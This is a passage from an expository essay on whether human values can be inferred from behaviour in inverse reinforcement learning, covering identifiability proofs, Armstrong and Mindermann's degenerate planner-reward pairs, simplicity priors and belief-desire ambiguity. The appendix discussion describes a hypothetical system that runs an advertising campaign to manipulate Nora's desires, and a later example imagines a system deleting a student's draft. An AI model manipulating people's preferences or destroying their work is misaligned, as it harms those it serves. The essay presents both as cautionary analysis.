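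| Choices between lotteries over complete histories | The same as for noisy comparisons of complete histories, plus the scale |

Noisy comparisons of short segments can determine the reward for every possible step, because a segment can be a single step or nothing. If $\beta = 1$ and a rater prefers a step to nothing 73% of the time, the reward for that step is $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1.

This depends on the formula for the noise. A rater who errs 27% of the time regardless of the stakes would produce the same 73%, and the calculation would then be meaningless. Skalse and colleagues warn about this. They also point out that a rater who never errs can be less informative than one who does, since her answers may reveal only an order. Suppose she ranks three outcomes whose true values are 0, 1 and either 1.5 or 10. A coin flip between the worst and the best is worth 0.75 in the first case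 and 5 in the second, so the ranking alone can't determine whether the flip is better than the middle outcome. Asking her to choose between lotteries would settle it.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when two data sources each rule out goals that the other can't, combining them always leaves fewer possible goals than either would alone. Unfortunately, most of the sources they studied leave similar sets of goals possible when the environment stays the same.

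### When the ambiguity is harmless

A designer doesn't need to know the true reward function if all the remaining candidates recommend the same thing. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a test. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would generate, and let $g(R)$ be whatever the designer wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. The data are good enough for this use if, for every pair of reward functions,

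$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \quad \text{implies} \quad g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

This is Koopmans and Reiersol's definition of an identified feature, with reward functions in place of hypotheses. In the two-state world, the ambiguity is harmless if $g$ is the optimal policy at $\gamma = 0.9$ but harmful if $g$ is the optimal policy at $\gamma = 0.5$.

Nearly every source of data is enough to find an optimal policy in the environment it came from. Error-free comparisons are the exception, for the reason the coin flip illustrates. This helps to explain why IRL can be useful in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Its designers probably didn't need to know whether those parameters were the drivers' true preferences, because the system recommended routes on the same kinds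 of roads to the same kinds of drivers.

That reassurance does not apply to an idealized target, which is supposed to guide a powerful AI in situations nobody has faced yet. The relevant $g$ therefore involves new environments.

### Carrying a reward function somewhere new

Skalse and colleagues prove a theorem about data that leaves open how an action's average reward is distributed across its possible outcomes. Such data includes the policies of perfectly and noisily rational agents. If the environment changes so that some actions have different probabilities of leading to various outcomes, the old data doesn't determine the average reward of those actions in the new environment. For any of these actions and any average reward, some reward function fits all the old data and gives the action that average.

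In the bus example, suppose the bus now goes to the beach 60% of the time, and the passenger's true reward is 1 for either destination, so the ride is still worth 1 on average. A rival reward function gives $-504$ for the beach and 506 for the museum. At the old odds its average was also 1, so it predicted the same choices as the true one. At the new odds its average is $0.6 \times (-504) + 0.4 \times 506 = -100$, and a system that used it would do a great deal to keep her off the bus. Her other trips to the beach are no evidence against it, because these rewards are for arriving there by bus.

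The rival needs absurd numbers, though, and ruling them out narrows the possibilities. If we assume that every reward is between $-10$ and 10, the ride at the new odds must be worth between $-0.8$ and 2.8. This range is an identified set, like the one in the survey with missing answers, and it narrows as the change in the odds gets smaller. So the theorem is most alarming for the few people who would not assume any limits on rewards.

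Skalse and colleagues add that redistribution disappears if rewards depend only on the state and the action, not the outcome. People do seem to care about outcomes. We could describe outcomes as extra states, but the observer would then need data about those states too. Shaping also remains possible under this restriction. In the two-state world, the outcome of every action is certain, so the shaped rewards could depend on the state and action alone, and the learned goal still reversed.

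An observer who is uncertain about an agent's reward function can still make some reliable predictions about new environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition for noisily rational agents. Suppose an observer has watched agents with the same reward function in two environments and wants an optimal policy for a third. Every reward function that fits the behavior in the first two will give the right policy in the third if and only if watching an agent there would teach the observer nothing more about the rewards. The observer can check this from the transition probabilities and discount factors alone.

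### Watching the same goal in different environments

The natural remedy is to watch the agent in more environments. Amin and Singh first set aside differences between rewards that no environment could reveal. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behavior everywhere as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, because adding a constant or changing the units doesn't affect a perfectly rational agent's choices. Ignoring these differences is harmless for one person, but units matter when several people's rewards have to be combined. Experiments can reduce the remaining ambiguity. In Amin and Singh's maze, an experimenter could put up walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent now goes to y, then y is valuable after all, and the distances give some indication of how valuable.

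They then imagine an experimenter who can make any action lead to any state, and show that very few experiments are enough. With 1,000 states, the procedure goes roughly as follows.

1. Pair up the states, and let the agent choose in each between staying there forever and switching to the partner. Its choices eliminate half the candidates for the best state. About 10 rounds leave only one, and another 10 find the worst.
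2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying forever and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. If the agent takes the gamble, the next round makes it less attractive, and if it stays, more attractive.
3. After about 7 such rounds, run for all the states at once, each state's position on the scale from worst to best is known to within 1%.

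That is fewer than 30 experiments, and in general the number grows only logarithmically with the number of states. The guarantee excludes agents that value all states equally, because such an agent could happen to make the same choices as any other agent.

No experimenter could do this to a person, who would have to face a real choice between keeping her present situation forever and gambling on the best and worst possible lives. So Amin and Singh also studied an experimenter who can choose only from a fixed menu of environments. They recommend choosing each new environment to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and prove that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy. In their simulated mazes, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With only a single maze, even their best method misjudged some square by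 more than 5. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop the separate experiments. Their system acts on a person's behalf in one task after another, and whenever its choice surprises her, she demonstrates what she would have done.

If an agent is noisily rational, observing it in two environments can be enough to identify its reward function. Cao and colleagues prove this for two agents who share a reward function but have different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each policy alone is consistent with any value function, but both must imply the same rewards, which gives $nk$ equations for the $2n$ unknown values. If the two environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward function up to an added constant. The observer must already know $\beta$, both discount factors and the transition probabilities.

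Rolland and colleagues made "different enough" easy to check. For each action $a$, let $T_a^1$ and $T_a^2$ be the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments, and stack the blocks

$$\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T_a^1 & I - \gamma_2 T_a^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

on top of each other. The policies identify the reward function up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, meaning its number of independent rows, is $2n - 1$. Rolland and colleagues tried 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them passed. If only the discount factor differs, the condition comes down to whether the agent's actions lead to sufficiently different places. The two-state world passes, so a noisy agent's choices at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ would reveal all four rewards, apart from a constant.

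Passing the rank test establishes that the reward is identified, but estimating it can still be very hard. At a second discount factor of $\gamma = 0.5$, the agent would stay in A 82% of the time under the true reward and 75% under the shaped one with $\Phi(B) = 1$. An observer would need about 130 choices to make that gap twice the standard error. If the second discount factor were 0.89 instead, the predictions would be 86.88% and 86.76%, and the observer would need around 350,000 choices. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that when the two situations are nearly alike, statistical errors in the policies can be large enough to obscure the answer.

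A single agent can be enough if it faces a deadline. As the deadline approaches, the agent has less future to plan for, so comparing its early and late choices separates immediate rewards from future ones, much as comparing two discount factors does. Cao and colleagues show that this works if the rewards don't change over time, the observer knows what the final state is worth, and the agent's actions can take it to enough different states.

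All of these results assume that the goal stays the same while the situation changes. The data can sometimes disprove this assumption but can't prove it. In the two-state world, two policies supply four probabilities, while a reward function takes only three numbers to specify once we ignore the constant, so some combinations of behavior would show that the two agents have no reward function in common. With people the assumption is doubtful, because those who are more patient may also want different things, and a person who moves to a new environment may change her mind about what matters. Maya's values depended on the order in which she heard two arguments, so observations of her before and after she heard them would reflect two different goals.

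### Things that nobody's choices affect

Rolland and colleagues also found a limit that observing the agent in more environments cannot overcome. Suppose part of the world, such as the weather, depends only on its own past, so the agent can't influence it. Adding a reward for sunshine then raises the value of every plan by the same amount. The agent therefore behaves the same whether it loves or hates sunshine, no matter how many climates we observe it in.

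One experiment used a grid where the wind pushes the agent around. Even unlimited data from any number of agents would not have identified the reward function. Yet after watching agents under four different wind patterns, the observer could work out an optimal policy for any other pattern, because what remained unknown had no effect on which actions were best. Assumptions can also make a reward function identifiable. In a model of a firm exposed to random changes in productivity, the reward function was not identified in general, but it was once the observer assumed that it was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment.

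For most purposes this limit is harmless, as it was in the windy grid. It is more serious for an idealized target, because a powerful AI might influence things that people never could. If nobody can change the weather, a perfectly rational person's choices will not show how much she would give up for a sunny day, and a machine that could control the weather would need that information. Asking her to compare two imaginary days that differ only in the weather might reveal it, if we can trust her answers.

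## Can behavior alone separate values from mistakes?

The methods that recover a rational person's goals from her choices require the observer to know how she turns goals into choices. Nobody knows this about real people. They forget things, act on false beliefs, put off what they mean to do, and offer more for a box of chocolates when the last digits of their Social Security number are high. These errors are systematic, so the formula for a noisily rational agent doesn't describe them. A person's planner is the rule, including all its biases, that turns her reward function into her policy. An observer has to infer both the planner and the reward function from the same behavior.

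Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether this is possible even in principle. They gave the observer everything that watching could provide: the person's complete policy and full knowledge of how the world responds. Further watching teaches this observer nothing, because he can already predict whatever she will do. They treated a planner $p$ as a function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the person's policy $\pi$ if

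$$p(R) = \pi.$$

To separate her values from her mistakes, the observer has to pick the right pair from all the compatible ones.

### Three explanations for choosing cake

Nora always takes cake when she could have fruit. At least three pairs are compatible with this.

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner | What a system serving her should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes cake and optimizes | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Cake |
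| She hates cake and anti-optimizes | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Fruit |
| She wants nothing and just acts this way | 0 | 0 | Takes cake, whatever the rewards | Anything |

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate and show how to build all three for any policy. Let $R_\pi$ give 1 to the action $\pi$ takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. An agent that always takes the action with the largest immediate reward then follows $\pi$ exactly. If we reverse the sign of every reward, an agent that always takes the action with the smallest immediate reward also follows $\pi$. For the woman who wants nothing, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner returns $\pi$ whatever reward it is given.

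Suppose we learn that Nora takes fruit whenever her doctor is at the table. All three explanations of her behavior can still fit. She may like fruit in front of doctors and choose what she likes, hate it there and choose what she hates, or want nothing and have one more habit. New environments helped with rational agents because the observer knew the planner and could work out what each goal would lead to. Here the observer can adjust the planner to fit whatever he sees.

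These three pairs are special cases of a theorem that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores $R$ and always returns $\pi$. Nora's choices are therefore compatible with a desire for cake, for fruit, or for as many paperclips as possible. We can learn slightly more about the planner from her behavior, because it rules out any planner that could never produce her policy, whatever the reward function, such as one that always takes fruit.

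The theorem's ambiguity also arises between explanations that people might actually offer, not only with planners that ignore their input and so can seem contrived. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by Armstrong, describes someone who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. He may want the coffee, or he may prefer to drink less but be unable to wake up without it, in which case a helpful system would wean him off. By similar reasoning, a system could conclude that avoiding heroin is his mistake, since after trying it he would behave like someone who wanted it. Most people would accept the correction about coffee and reject the one about heroin, but his behavior is consistent with both.

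An idealization procedure $D$ is supposed to remove a person's mistakes and keep her values. Someone must first decide which is which, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that her complete policy doesn't determine the answer. They compare this to David Hume's point that a description of how things are can't establish how they ought to be without a further premise.

### Half of the worst possible regret

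A designer who can't rule out any reward function might look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a limit on this for a different problem, in which a faulty sensor may corrupt the rewards a system sees. They imagine a household robot that gets its highest observed reward by standing in the shower, where the water short-circuits its sensor. The shower reward may be false, but if any sort of corruption is possible, the reward for baking cakes may be the false one instead. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to human behavior, with an unknown planner in place of the unknown corruption.

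The proof pairs every reward function with its mirror image. Suppose a system will serve Nora ten desserts, each either cake or fruit. If she likes cake, each slice is worth 1 and each piece of fruit 0. In the mirror image, cake is worth 0 and fruit 1. Both reward functions fit her behavior if each is combined with the right planner. A system that brings cake $G$ times has a regret of $10 - G$ if she likes cake and $G$ if she likes fruit. The two regrets add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The lowest regret the system can guarantee is therefore 5, which it achieves by bringing cake five times.

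The general case works in the same way. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn under $R$ over $t$ steps, with every reward between 0 and 1, and let the system's policy earn $G$. Its regret under $R$ is $M - G$. The mirror image turns each reward $r$ into $1 - r$, so the system earns $t - G$ there, while the best possible policy earns $t - m$. The regret is then $G - m$, and

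$$(M - G) + (G - m) = M - m.$$

The right-hand side is the largest regret any policy could have under $R$. At least one of the two regrets on the left must be at least half that large. If we choose the $R$ for which $M - m$ is greatest, then every policy risks at least half of the worst possible regret.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related result about the share of attainable value that a policy loses. In its simplest example, the true goal is to occupy one of two states, but the agent doesn't know which. It can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value whichever goal is true.

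A cautious system risks half the maximum regret, while a system that settled on one explanation of Nora and got the sign wrong would have a regret of 10 out of 10. But the bound is a worst case over a set that includes every mirror image, and it doesn't measure how probable that case is. If we assume that Nora doesn't hate everything she chooses, we can drop her mirror image, and the argument no longer applies.

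### When the system can change what she does

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use the same pairs to describe manipulation. Nora's policy covers every situation, including what she would do after an advertising campaign designed to make her buy a cake every hour. Two explanations predict the same purchases after the campaign. She may be rational and want hourly cake only if she has seen the campaign, or she may still want what she wanted before, and the campaign overrode her judgment.

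Suppose a system gives the hourly-cake explanation a probability of 1%. Serving her ordinary wants is worth 10 under either explanation. Running the campaign is worth 9.5 if she doesn't really want hourly cake afterward and 100 if she does, because that desire is easy to satisfy. The expected value of the campaign is $0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 9.5 \approx 10.4$, which exceeds 10, so the system runs it. If Nora is irrational, the system has another reason to interfere even when it knows her goals, since it could pursue them better than she does. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism doesn't yet include anything like self-determination, which might count against interfering.

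### Are the wrong explanations more complicated?

When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for the machine-learning conference NIPS pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret bound, and considered the claim about simplicity to be the paper's real contribution (NIPS reviews, 2018).

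Complexity here is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs a full description of something. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million random digits do not. A simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit, so an explanation that takes ten more bits starts out about a thousand times less probable.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove two things about this measure. The first concerns the degenerate pairs. Take the simplest compatible pair, whatever it turns out to be, and extend the program that outputs it:

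1. Apply the planner to the reward function, which gives $\pi$.
2. Wrap $\pi$ in an instruction to ignore the reward function.
3. Attach a reward of zero everywhere.

The program now outputs the explanation in which Nora wants nothing. If the added steps take $c$ bits, this explanation is at most $c$ bits longer than the simplest one. Similar additions produce the other two degenerate pairs.

They also prove that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function hardly changes the pair's complexity. The planner $-p$ responds to any reward function as $p$ would respond to its negative. Then $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so the reversed pair is compatible with $\pi$ whenever the original is. The complexities of the two pairs differ by at most $c$ bits.

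The constant $c$ depends on the programming language. In a language invented so that the single character 0 stands for the correct account of Nora's values, that account would be the simplest by far. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, those that can express steps like these briefly. The NIPS reviewer, who read an earlier draft with a more elaborate version of the theorem, complained that the constant might be large and asked for an upper limit on it.

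The size of $c$ matters more than the phrase "comparable complexity" suggests. If a degenerate pair is 160 bits longer than the reasonable pair, which is about twenty characters of code, a simplicity prior favors the reasonable pair by $2^{160}$ to 1. So the proof about degenerate pairs shows that they are at most $c$ bits more complex than the simplest pair, but not that Occam's razor picks one of them.

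The result about reversed signs is harder to avoid. Programmers can write the same problem as maximizing a reward or minimizing a cost, and neither version has to be longer. Simplicity therefore gives no evident reason to prefer the hypothesis that Nora pursues what she likes over the hypothesis that she pursues what she hates. To tell them apart, an observer has to make the identifying assumption that people mostly try to get what they want, which hardly anyone would dispute.

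Armstrong has said that two bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but that others almost as bad would then take their place. For example, one could split all situations into two groups and say that Nora wants nothing in one and loves everything she does in the other. The proposal that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex would not exclude this pair. Penalizing programs that take a long time to run doesn't help either, because simulating a Nora who wants nothing takes no longer than simulating the policy itself.

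### The part that remains a conjecture

To conclude that Occam's razor favors the degenerate pairs over the reasonable one, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the reasonable pair to be considerably more complex. They call a pair "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgments about what is rational. They can't prove anything about its complexity without a formal definition of "reasonable", which would probably solve the whole problem, so they offer informal arguments and call the claim a conjecture.

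One argument is that a reasonable pair contains a great deal of information about bias. The planner has to specify how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what Nora will pay, and why the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. Degenerate pairs need none of this information, since they imply either that she never makes a mistake or that she always makes the worst possible choice.

They also argue that this information isn't already in the policy. Americans and Indians explain the same behavior in systematically different ways. People disagree about which answers to a well-known puzzle about gambles are rational, and some switch sides after hearing an argument. A pair judged reasonable would therefore reflect the judge's culture and history. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's goals from their behavior and haven't found one.

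The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the proofs but argued that the reasonable pair, however complex, might still be the simplest way to produce the policy. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Nora's behavior is a million bits long and works by running her real planner on her real goals. The reasonable pair then takes about a million bits as well. The degenerate pairs have to contain the policy, so they take a million bits plus a wrapper of perhaps 100, and simplicity favors the reasonable pair by $2^{100}$ to 1. Now suppose that another program, containing nothing that resembles her goals, reproduces her behavior in 900,000 bits. The degenerate pair in which she wants nothing then takes 900,100 bits, and the reasonable pair is almost 100,000 bits longer. Both cases are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs.

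Kokotajlo added that containing more information doesn't make something more complex in the relevant sense. For example, a recipe contains more information than a photograph of the finished dish, but may be a smaller file.

### Does the same argument undermine physics?

Kokotajlo also said that the argument would count equally against Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining laws with initial conditions, much as we explain a policy by combining a planner with a reward function. This split also has degenerate versions. The initial conditions could be empty, with a single law that specifies all of history, or they could contain all of history, with laws that do nothing. Either version can be specified by taking the shortest true description of history and adding a short instruction to treat it as the law or the initial conditions. Most people still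 expect to find the real laws with Occam's razor, given enough data, so perhaps we could find real values the same way.

Physicists can predict events without choosing between theories that make the same predictions. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines invisible angels who push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. This theory makes the same predictions as Einstein's, so an engineer could use either. The explanations of Nora's behavior also make the same predictions, but a system would bring her different desserts depending on which explanation it acted on.

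Kokotajlo replied that physicists want to answer counterfactual questions as well as make predictions, such as whether a nuclear war would have followed if someone had posted the launch codes online. The usual method is to change the initial conditions and apply the same laws. If the only law were that actual history happens, posting the codes would have made no difference, which is absurd. So how an explanation is divided into laws and initial conditions matters in physics too.

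Armstrong answered that the policy already includes counterfactuals, since it specifies what Nora would do in situations that never arise. A physicist with unlimited intelligence and data about every actual and hypothetical event would have nothing left to discover, but someone with the same knowledge of Nora's behavior would still have to decide what she wants. Another participant suggested what may be the best reason physics is easier. Physicists see the same laws act on many different conditions, because each moment's state of the world is a new input, but we see a person's planner act on only one reward function, her own. To learn the planner the way physicists learn laws, we would have to give her other goals and watch what she did. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and proposes a similar approach, collecting behavior on tasks whose rewards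 the researcher already knows.

The parallel with physics fails to rescue Occam's razor, but that doesn't establish the conjecture. Armstrong further argued that a reasonable pair lets us compute both Nora's behavior and how far each of her choices falls short of her own goals, so it should take a longer program to specify than her behavior alone, just as a compressed file that unpacks into two unrelated pictures has to be bigger than one that unpacks into only the first. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the point at issue. If the shortest program for Nora's behavior already runs her planner on her goals, including the facts about her biases doesn't make it any longer. Neither could prove his position. Armstrong granted that Kokotajlo might be right, but he took the failure to find any simple way of deriving biases from behavior as evidence against it.

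Kokotajlo suspected that Occam's razor would be insufficient for a different reason. He expected the simplest account of a human mind to have many components, with no clean division into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to argue about which components a system should serve and which it should try to improve on. In one of his examples, a man says he cares about the poor but gives little, and gives it conspicuously. The simpler explanation is that he wants to look caring, rather than that he cares and has a long list of excuses. That explanation may well be right about what drives him now, but it doesn't settle what he would want after reflection, because he might, like Fred with his hatred of Steve, prefer to become the person he pretends to be.

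Even if the reasonable pair were the simplest, choosing it for its simplicity would mean relying on a prior. In science, simple theories have earned some trust by predicting new observations better than complicated ones. But two explanations of the same policy always make the same predictions, so behavior can't show that the simpler one predicts better.

People regularly interpret each other's behavior, and they often agree about who wants what and who is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and they see finding a small but sufficient set of them as the natural next step.

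### Beliefs and desires

Mistakes often come from false beliefs, and economists noticed long before the work on IRL that we can't fully separate beliefs from desires by observing choices. Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example. Alice holds a hand that almost nothing could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, which means she matches his bet and the better hand wins. She may want the money and believe, based on her cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites, but each leads her to call when combined with the matching belief.

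In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's choices between uncertain prospects are consistent in certain ways, we can represent her as assigning probabilities to events and values to outcomes, and always choosing the prospect with the highest expected value. The probabilities are unique only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same to her whatever else happens, so we need that assumption to infer her beliefs from her bets.

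Ruth lives beside a river, and she doesn't care whether she gets a dollar if it floods this year or a dollar if it doesn't. She may think a flood is 50% likely and value the dollar equally in both cases, or she may think a flood is 10% likely but value the dollar nine times as much in a flood, when she would badly need it. A bet that pays $x$ dollars in a flood and $y$ otherwise is worth $0.5x + 0.5y$ on the first account and $(0.1 \times 9)x + 0.9y = 0.9x + 0.9y$ on the second, so both accounts rank all such bets in the same order.

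In general, her choices depend only on the product of probability and value in each state. Let $p(s)$ be her probability for state $s$ and $u(s, x)$ the value to her of getting $x$ in that state. For any other set of positive probabilities $q(s)$, we can define

$$u'(s,x) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(s,x),$$

and the new probabilities and values will predict exactly the same bets. Her bets are therefore consistent with any probability of a flood except 0 and 1.

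An idealization procedure that corrects Ruth's beliefs will give different results on the two accounts. Suppose the true probability is 10%. If she already believed that, learning it changes nothing, and she still treats the two dollars as equally good. If she believed 50%, she now values the flood dollar at 0.1 and the dry dollar at 0.9, so it would take nine dollars in a flood to make up for one in a dry year. A system that bought insurance for the informed Ruth would buy far more if she had originally believed 10% than if she had believed 50%.

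*Realism and representations in decision theory* holds that representations can yield the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent, and applies the point to values that depend on the state of the world. Ruth's case supports this, because the two accounts agree about every bet but disagree about what she would do after reading a reliable forecast. Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, argues that any complete solution to the problem needs preferences that go beyond choices. For instance, Ruth might judge whether an extra dollar would matter more to her in a flood or in a dry year, although no bet lets her choose which year she will have.

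### A theory without gambles

Savage's approach also requires people to rank some strange prospects, such as fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads and rain if it lands tails, even though the coin doesn't affect the weather. Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory that avoids this, and Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that a person in this theory ranks propositions, such as "I have a swim with friends", while keeping her beliefs about what causes what. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. The swim might end in cramp, and the cramp might end in drowning, so no proposition has a value independent of belief.

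This makes the theory more realistic, but a complete ranking may then leave the probabilities undetermined. Let $P$ and $U$ be probabilities and values that fit someone's ranking, with values scaled so that the average over everything that might happen is zero. Then for any number $k$ that keeps $1 + kU(A)$ positive for every proposition $A$,

$$P'(A) = P(A)\,(1 + kU(A)), \qquad U'(A) = \frac{U(A)}{1 + kU(A)}$$

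fit the same ranking. The new probabilities still add up to 1, because the extra terms average to zero. Here is what happens to a farmer's views about the coming harvest when $k = 0.5$.

| Harvest | Original probability | Original value | New probability | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 25% | 1 | 37.5% | 0.67 |
| Ordinary | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Bad | 25% | −1 | 12.5% | −2 |

In the original columns, the farmer thinks good and bad harvests are equally likely, and she wants a good one as much as she wants to avoid a bad one. In the new columns, she thinks a good harvest is more likely, but a bad one also matters more to her. Both versions give the same ranking, even for combinations. "Good or ordinary" is worth 0.33 in one version and 0.29 in the other, and in both it ranks between an ordinary harvest and a good one. "Good or bad" is worth exactly as much as an ordinary harvest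 in both. If nothing she considers is better than the good harvest or worse than the bad one, $k$ can be any number between −1 and 1, so her probability of a good harvest could be anything between 0 and 50%.

The two versions imply different choices once the farmer learns that the true chances are 25%, 50% and 25%. If the original columns describe her, an uncertain harvest is still worth as much to her as an ordinary one. If the new columns do, the uncertain harvest is now worth $0.25 \times 0.67 - 0.25 \times 2 \approx -0.33$, and she would give something up for a guaranteed ordinary harvest.

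Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* shows that the probabilities are sometimes unique. The formula suggests that this happens when some prospects are good without limit and others are bad without limit, because any nonzero $k$ would then make some probability negative. Limits on rewards helped rule out some of the goals that could explain a rational passenger's bus rides, but in the farmer's case they allow other probabilities.

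### Choosing what to hold fixed

IRL has the same problem with beliefs. In the two-state world, an observer who doesn't know a noisily rational agent's beliefs has to infer nine numbers from only two probabilities: four rewards, four beliefs about where the actions lead, and a discount factor. Rawat and Rust describe research that made progress by fixing the rewards. A professional tennis player presumably wants to win the game, so researchers could set the reward to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, then use serve directions to infer what players believed about their chances. They also had to restrict the form of those beliefs.

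Economists more often assume what people believe. Under rational expectations, people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which a researcher can estimate from data. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and it seems especially badly suited to an idealized target. An observer who assumed that Fred knew what was in the boxes would have to conclude from his request for box A that he didn't want the diamond.

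## Which assumptions about human error make values identifiable?

Assuming that people's beliefs are correct leads to the wrong conclusion about Fred, but without any assumption about error, an observer can't rule out any reward function. The observer therefore needs an assumption that allows for mistakes but limits them. Researchers have proposed several, which differ in how much they narrow the identified set and in whether any behavior could disprove them.

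### A bias whose form is known

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when the 30th day arrives they take the $100. An agent with a constant discount factor would never switch. Psychologists often explain the switch by hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward $d$ days away by $1 + kd$, where $k$ measures impatience. With $k = 1$, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, but 30 days earlier the $100 is worth 3.23 and the $110 is worth 3.44.

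In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built this bias and the possibility of false beliefs into a planner, then used it to infer simulated people's preferences from short walks around a neighborhood. In one example, Alice sets out for lunch on the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way. Another branch was closer to her starting point, so she would have gone there if she had wanted donuts all along. The planner explains her behavior by modeling her as someone who wanted the cafe, failed to foresee the temptation, and gave in when the donuts were near.

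Suppose the closer branch is 5 minutes from Alice's starting point, the branch on her route is 6 and the cafe is 8. Let $k = 1$ per minute. She heads for the cafe only if it is worth more than $9/6 = 1.5$ times as much to her as the donuts. One minute from the branch on her route, she gives in only if the cafe is worth less than $4/2 = 2$ times as much. The ratio must therefore be between 1.5 and 2. Even an observer who doesn't know $k$ can place the ratio between 1.25 and 3, and so conclude that Alice values the cafe more, although she ate donuts.

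That conclusion depends on assuming that Alice knows the neighborhood and that the two branches are equally good. When Evans and colleagues dropped these assumptions and asked people to explain the walk, the most common explanations included that she didn't know about the closer branch and that she preferred the donuts at the other one. The algorithm also ranked both kinds of explanation above temptation.

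In another test, the simulated person chose donuts on two walks and the cafe on one, when she took a detour that avoided the donut shop. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that she preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. An algorithm without the bias inferred that she preferred donuts. Agreement with human judges suggests that the algorithm makes roughly the assumptions people make about each other, but it can't show that those assumptions are true. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard as a priority.

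Someone's choices can count against hyperbolic discounting if she never reverses her preferences. If she does reverse them, none of her choices shows which preference was the mistake. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted value as what she really wants, but someone else might say that she judges the appeal of $100 most accurately on the day she can have it.

A biased person's behavior can reveal more about their values than a rational person's would, if the observer is right about the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a person near a dangerous hole who can move toward either of two rewards, one larger than the other. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the move doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the move shows their preference.

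### Learning the mistakes from known goals

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) use an example to show the danger of assuming the wrong bias. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work, but an observer who assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night. A system that concluded this might delete the draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

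Researchers have tried to learn the planner, the process by which a person turns goals into actions, instead of assuming it. If we know what someone wants on some tasks, we can see how her behavior departs from the best way of getting it, and use that to infer her goals on other tasks. This assumes that she plans the same way on both sets of tasks. Researchers have also tried a version without known goals, which assumes only that she is close to rational.

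Their test used 12 kinds of simulated demonstrators in small mazes where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind planned perfectly, five had a bias such as shortsightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. In the version with known goals, a neural network learned to imitate a demonstrator's planning in 7,000 mazes whose rewards it was given, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 more. The score was the reward a system would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum possible.

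| How the network modeled the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| As perfectly rational | 67% |
| As noisily rational | 80% |
| With a planner learned from known rewards | 90% |
| With a planner that began as rational and then adjusted | 86% |
| With a planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 3% |

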